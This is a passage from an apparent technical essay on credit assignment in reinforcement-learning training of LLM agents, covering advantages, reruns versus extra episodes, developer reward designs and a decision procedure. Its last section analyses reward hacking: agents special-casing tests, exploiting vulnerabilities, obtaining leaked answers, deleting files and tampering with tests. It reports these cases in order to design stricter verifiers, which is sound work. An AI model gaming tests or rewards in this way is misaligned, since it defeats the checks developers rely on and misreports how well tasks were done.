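| Plan | Success rate | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
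| Encyclopaedia | 90% | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 |
| Archive, then the right document | 100% | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | −0.4 + 0.9 = 0.5 |

Training on Q would favour the encyclopaedia because its success rate counts at both turns. The advantages count only changes in the chance of success, so they favour the archive.

This limits the earlier warning about measuring progress with a separate prover. If a broad query helps the prover but not the agent, the agent gains credit for the query and then loses more when it fails to sift the results. The total is correct if the trainer estimates the advantages well and sums them over the whole episode, but estimation errors can accumulate over many steps.

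### Rewards in recent open-weight models

Some developers of leading open-weight models have described how they reward agents. For the DeepSeek-V4 models, DeepSeek first used GRPO to train specialist models in different fields. It scored answers with fixed rules or test cases where they were easy to check. For other tasks, the model being trained also judged the results against a rubric, and DeepSeek trained the model to answer and to judge at the same time.

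DeepSeek then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation. The final model attempts tasks itself, and training moves the final model's probabilities for each token closer to a specialist's. This gives the final model a separate signal for every token. But the signal measures disagreement with the specialist, and a token can differ from the specialist's choice without affecting the result of the task.

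*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the same combination of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, with no new training algorithm. The reward includes a penalty for long reasoning that shrinks when the user asks for more effort. The trainer compares each attempt only with others at the same effort level. DeepSeek attributes "essentially all of the observed gains" to larger, more varied and more verifiable sets of tasks and environments. It also reports that coding performance kept improving as reinforcement learning continued.

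This is good evidence that a developer can greatly improve an agent without changing the algorithm, but weaker evidence that a better algorithm would add little, because DeepSeek kept the algorithm fixed.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 includes a coordinating agent that hands work to other agents. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), its reward was:

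reward = task result + λ₁ × speed-up from parallel work + λ₂ × completion of delegated work

Moonshot gradually reduced both λ values to zero, so by the end of training the reward depended only on the task result. The extra terms encouraged the agent to try parallel work early without permanently rewarding it for creating unnecessary helpers.

The developers of GLM-4.5 used outcome supervision and repeatedly trained the model on its own outputs. *GLM-5* (2026) describes new methods that let the successor model learn continuously from long interactions, without waiting for every episode in a batch to finish.

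These descriptions show that outcome rewards play a large part in training capable agents, but we can't tell from them whether the developers tried reruns and found them worse.

### Long tasks and limited budgets

The main argument against relying on observed outcomes is that no trainer has unlimited episodes. In the 64-turn coding set-up that Zhang cites, agents used about 131,000 tokens per episode. If all 64 turns matter equally, ranking two actions correctly 95% of the time takes about 86 episodes per action, by the earlier calculation. That is more than 22 million tokens for one decision, even if every episode reached the same state.

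Lessons that carry over between tasks reduce this number, but a decision that depends on an unusual combination of files and errors may never recur.

Experiments also suggest that extra episodes have limited value. Surio and colleagues found that doubling GRPO's episodes raised the smaller search model's accuracy by only 0.7 points, and Li and colleagues found that CRR beat GRPO by five points with equal training time. These results come from two groups using fairly small models, so a developer training a much larger agent can't assume the same gains.

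### Four branches or two more episodes

Suppose an episode has 20 turns, and the trainer starts one branch after each of turns 4, 8, 12 and 16. The branches run for 16, 12, 8 and 4 more turns, or 40 in total, which is as many as two more full episodes. The trainer could instead use those turns to triple the number of ordinary episodes.

This estimate leaves out saving and restoring states. It also assumes that every turn takes the same amount of compute, although later turns have longer transcripts. If the compute for a turn grew in proportion to its position in the episode, the four branches would take about as much compute as 2.8 episodes. Reusing the model's saved calculations for the earlier text should keep the figure closer to two.

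To compare the noise, let f be the share of the variation in results that events before the branch have already settled. If the agent succeeds half the time and single actions have small effects, the difference between the original result and an independent branch has this variance:

2 × 0.25 × (1 − f)

The table assumes that each turn determines an equal share of the result. The last column uses the average correlation of 0.57 from the TWICE experiments, which may be too high for 20-turn episodes.

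| Branch after turn | Cost in turns | Already settled | Variance, independent branch | Variance, coupled branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 12 | 40% | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 12 | 8 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 4 | 80% | 0.10 | 0.04 |

With whole-episode credit, the signal from one episode has a variance of 0.25. If the two extra episodes contain comparable decisions, averaging all three signals reduces the variance to 0.083. None of the independent branches has a variance this low, and one would only if at least five-sixths of the variation was already settled.

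If the decision is so unusual that the extra episodes provide no information about it, the relevant comparison is with 0.25. An independent branch then does better once more than half of the variation is already determined, as it is after turns 12 and 16. Late branches also take less computation, but a trainer shouldn't choose late turns for that reason alone, because an early decision may have a much larger effect.

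Tripling the episodes also reduces noise at the other 16 turns, which branching doesn't affect. By this calculation, more episodes are usually better when lessons carry over between tasks, unless the trainer can couple the branches or identify the few turns that matter.

Reruns did better in the experiments than this calculation suggests, and it isn't clear why. Both CRR and TWICE concentrated their reruns on promising decisions, and TWICE coupled its branches. The calculation also leaves out any damage that misleading signals do when updates are large. A trainer should therefore test both options rather than rely on the calculation alone.

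### A decision procedure

The following checks start with the cheapest. They assume that the trainer has already looked for serious faults in the verifier.

Reruns are most useful on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so the trainer should count these tasks before adding reruns. If the agent solves a task with probability p, a group of eight episodes will include both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when it is 0.1 and 8% when it is 0.01. If the agent almost always fails, most reruns will fail too, and the trainer should first look for easier tasks or a stronger model to imitate. If the agent almost always succeeds, it needs harder tasks.

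**2. The length of the task matters.** In an episode of one or two turns, there is little credit to divide between turns, so running more episodes is a sensible default. Reruns become more worthwhile as the number of turns grows, provided that several turns affect the result. No study has established a general cut-off.

**3. Measure how much the actions differ.** The trainer can restore a sample of states, draw two actions from the policy in each, and continue twice after each action. Then:

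average squared advantage = chance that both continuations succeed after the same action − chance that both succeed after separately drawn actions

In the two-query example, these chances are 0.26 and 0.25. Their difference, 0.01, is the square of the 0.1 advantage. Russo's action-influence is the same quantity divided by V².

This test needs a fairly large sample. With 500 states, or 2,000 continuations, the standard error is about 0.01 when the agent succeeds half the time. That is enough to detect a typical advantage of 0.2, whose square is 0.04, but not one of 0.1, whose square is 0.01. If the measured spread is close to zero, credit assignment has little to add, although there could still be a few important decisions that barely change the average.

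**4. Find out where the luck comes from.** The same continuations give an estimate of f for a task with success rate p:

f = (chance that both succeed after separately drawn actions − p²) / (p × (1 − p))

If half the states lead to success 90% of the time and the others 10%, differences between states account for f = (0.41 − 0.25) / 0.25 = 64% of the variance in outcomes. A high f favours reruns, which cancel this part of the variation.

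To measure luck from the environment, the trainer can restore a state and repeat the recorded actions exactly. Any variation in the results comes from the environment or the grader. If the results vary a lot, coupling won't help much, and the trainer will need more reruns per decision or a baseline that uses server logs.

**5. Measurements of a rerun's overhead should include restoring the state.** If restoring a state takes half the resources of an episode, the four branches in the 20-turn example will use as much as four extra episodes instead of two. CRR lost its advantage when its overhead was four times the measured level. But DeepSeek describes sandboxes that can resume from a snapshot within milliseconds, so restoring states may add little overhead for a developer that has already built such a system for other reasons.

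**6. Short training runs can compare the options.** The trainer should give each option the same compute, as in the audit, and repeat each run with several random seeds. If the difference between options is smaller than the variation between seeds, the simpler method is the better choice.

The table gives reasonable starting points for some common cases.

| Setting | What to try first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
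| One or two turns | More episodes | There is little credit to divide |
| Search in a fixed collection | Coupled reruns on tasks with mixed results | Restoring is cheap and the environment adds no luck |
| Long coding tasks in containers | A few reruns at uncertain edits | Whole episodes are expensive, but many states can be restored |
| Simulations in which states repeat exactly | Comparing visits to the same state | It costs almost nothing extra |
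| Live websites | More episodes, perhaps with a critic | The trainer can't restore the state |

### When the correct estimate favours cheating

None of these methods can repair a bad reward. Suppose a coding agent can write an honest fix, which passes the tests 50% of the time, or special-case the tests by writing code that returns the expected answers only for the inputs they use. The special-cased code passes 95% of the time. If the agent currently cheats in 10% of its attempts:

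V = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.545

A(cheat) = 0.95 − 0.545 = +0.405

A(honest fix) = 0.5 − 0.545 = −0.045

These advantages are exact, and training on them will teach the agent to cheat. Better estimation may make it learn to cheat faster. About four pairs of independent reruns are enough to rank cheating above the honest fix 95% of the time, compared with 33 pairs to rank the two search queries correctly as often. Imitating successful episodes would also teach the agent to cheat. Each exact round would multiply the odds of cheating by 1.9, so the agent would cheat in 73% of its attempts after five rounds and 99% after ten.

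In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek says that its agents frequently tried to exploit the reward during training. Some used recently disclosed software vulnerabilities, and some obtained leaked answers from the services that supplied software packages. Others crashed their environments by deleting essential files. DeepSeek restricted the agents' access but still saw agents looking for exploits during testing. Finer credit doesn't seem to prevent such behavior. Li and colleagues found that agents tampered with tests about as often after training with CRR as with GRPO.

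A better verifier changes the values that the reruns estimate. Suppose the trainer adds hidden tests, and the special-cased code then passes only 5% of the time while the honest fix still passes 50%. If the agent cheats in 10% of its attempts, the advantage of cheating falls to −0.405 and the advantage of the honest fix rises to +0.045. If the trainer saved the final files from earlier branches, it can regrade them without rerunning the agent.

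The verifier has to be better when the honest task is harder. The table shows the share of otherwise successful cheats that the verifier must catch to make cheating worse than an honest attempt.

| Success rate of an honest fix | If a caught cheat scores 0 | If a caught cheat scores −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 8% |
| 50% | 47% | 24% |
| 10% | 89% | 45% |

Hard tasks therefore need much stricter checking. Penalizing detected cheats helps, but it also strengthens the training pressure toward cheats that the verifier misses. The share of cheats that the verifier catches may fall as training continues, so the trainer has to keep measuring it.

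DeepSeek checks its coding tasks before using them for training. One agent designs the task and its tests, and another sets up the environment and removes traces of the solution. Several other agents attempt the task. A separate inspector reads their attempts and looks for errors, mismatches between the tests and the instructions, and ways to cheat. If it finds a problem, a repair agent changes the task and the checks begin again. DeepSeek repeats the quality check when it uses a task in a new training run, because new attempts may reveal new faults.

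How the trainer handles crashes is also part of the verifier. Suppose a command crashes the environment half the time, and the agent succeeds in 80% of the episodes that continue. The command's true success rate is 40%, but it will appear to be 80% if the trainer discards the crashed episodes. DeepSeek avoids this error by counting a crash as a failure.

Reruns can also help a trainer find faults in a verifier. If editing a test file raises the pass rate by 45 percentage points, that action will appear near the top of a list of actions ranked by estimated effect. A person who reads the top of that list may find the fault before the agent learns to exploit it on most tasks.
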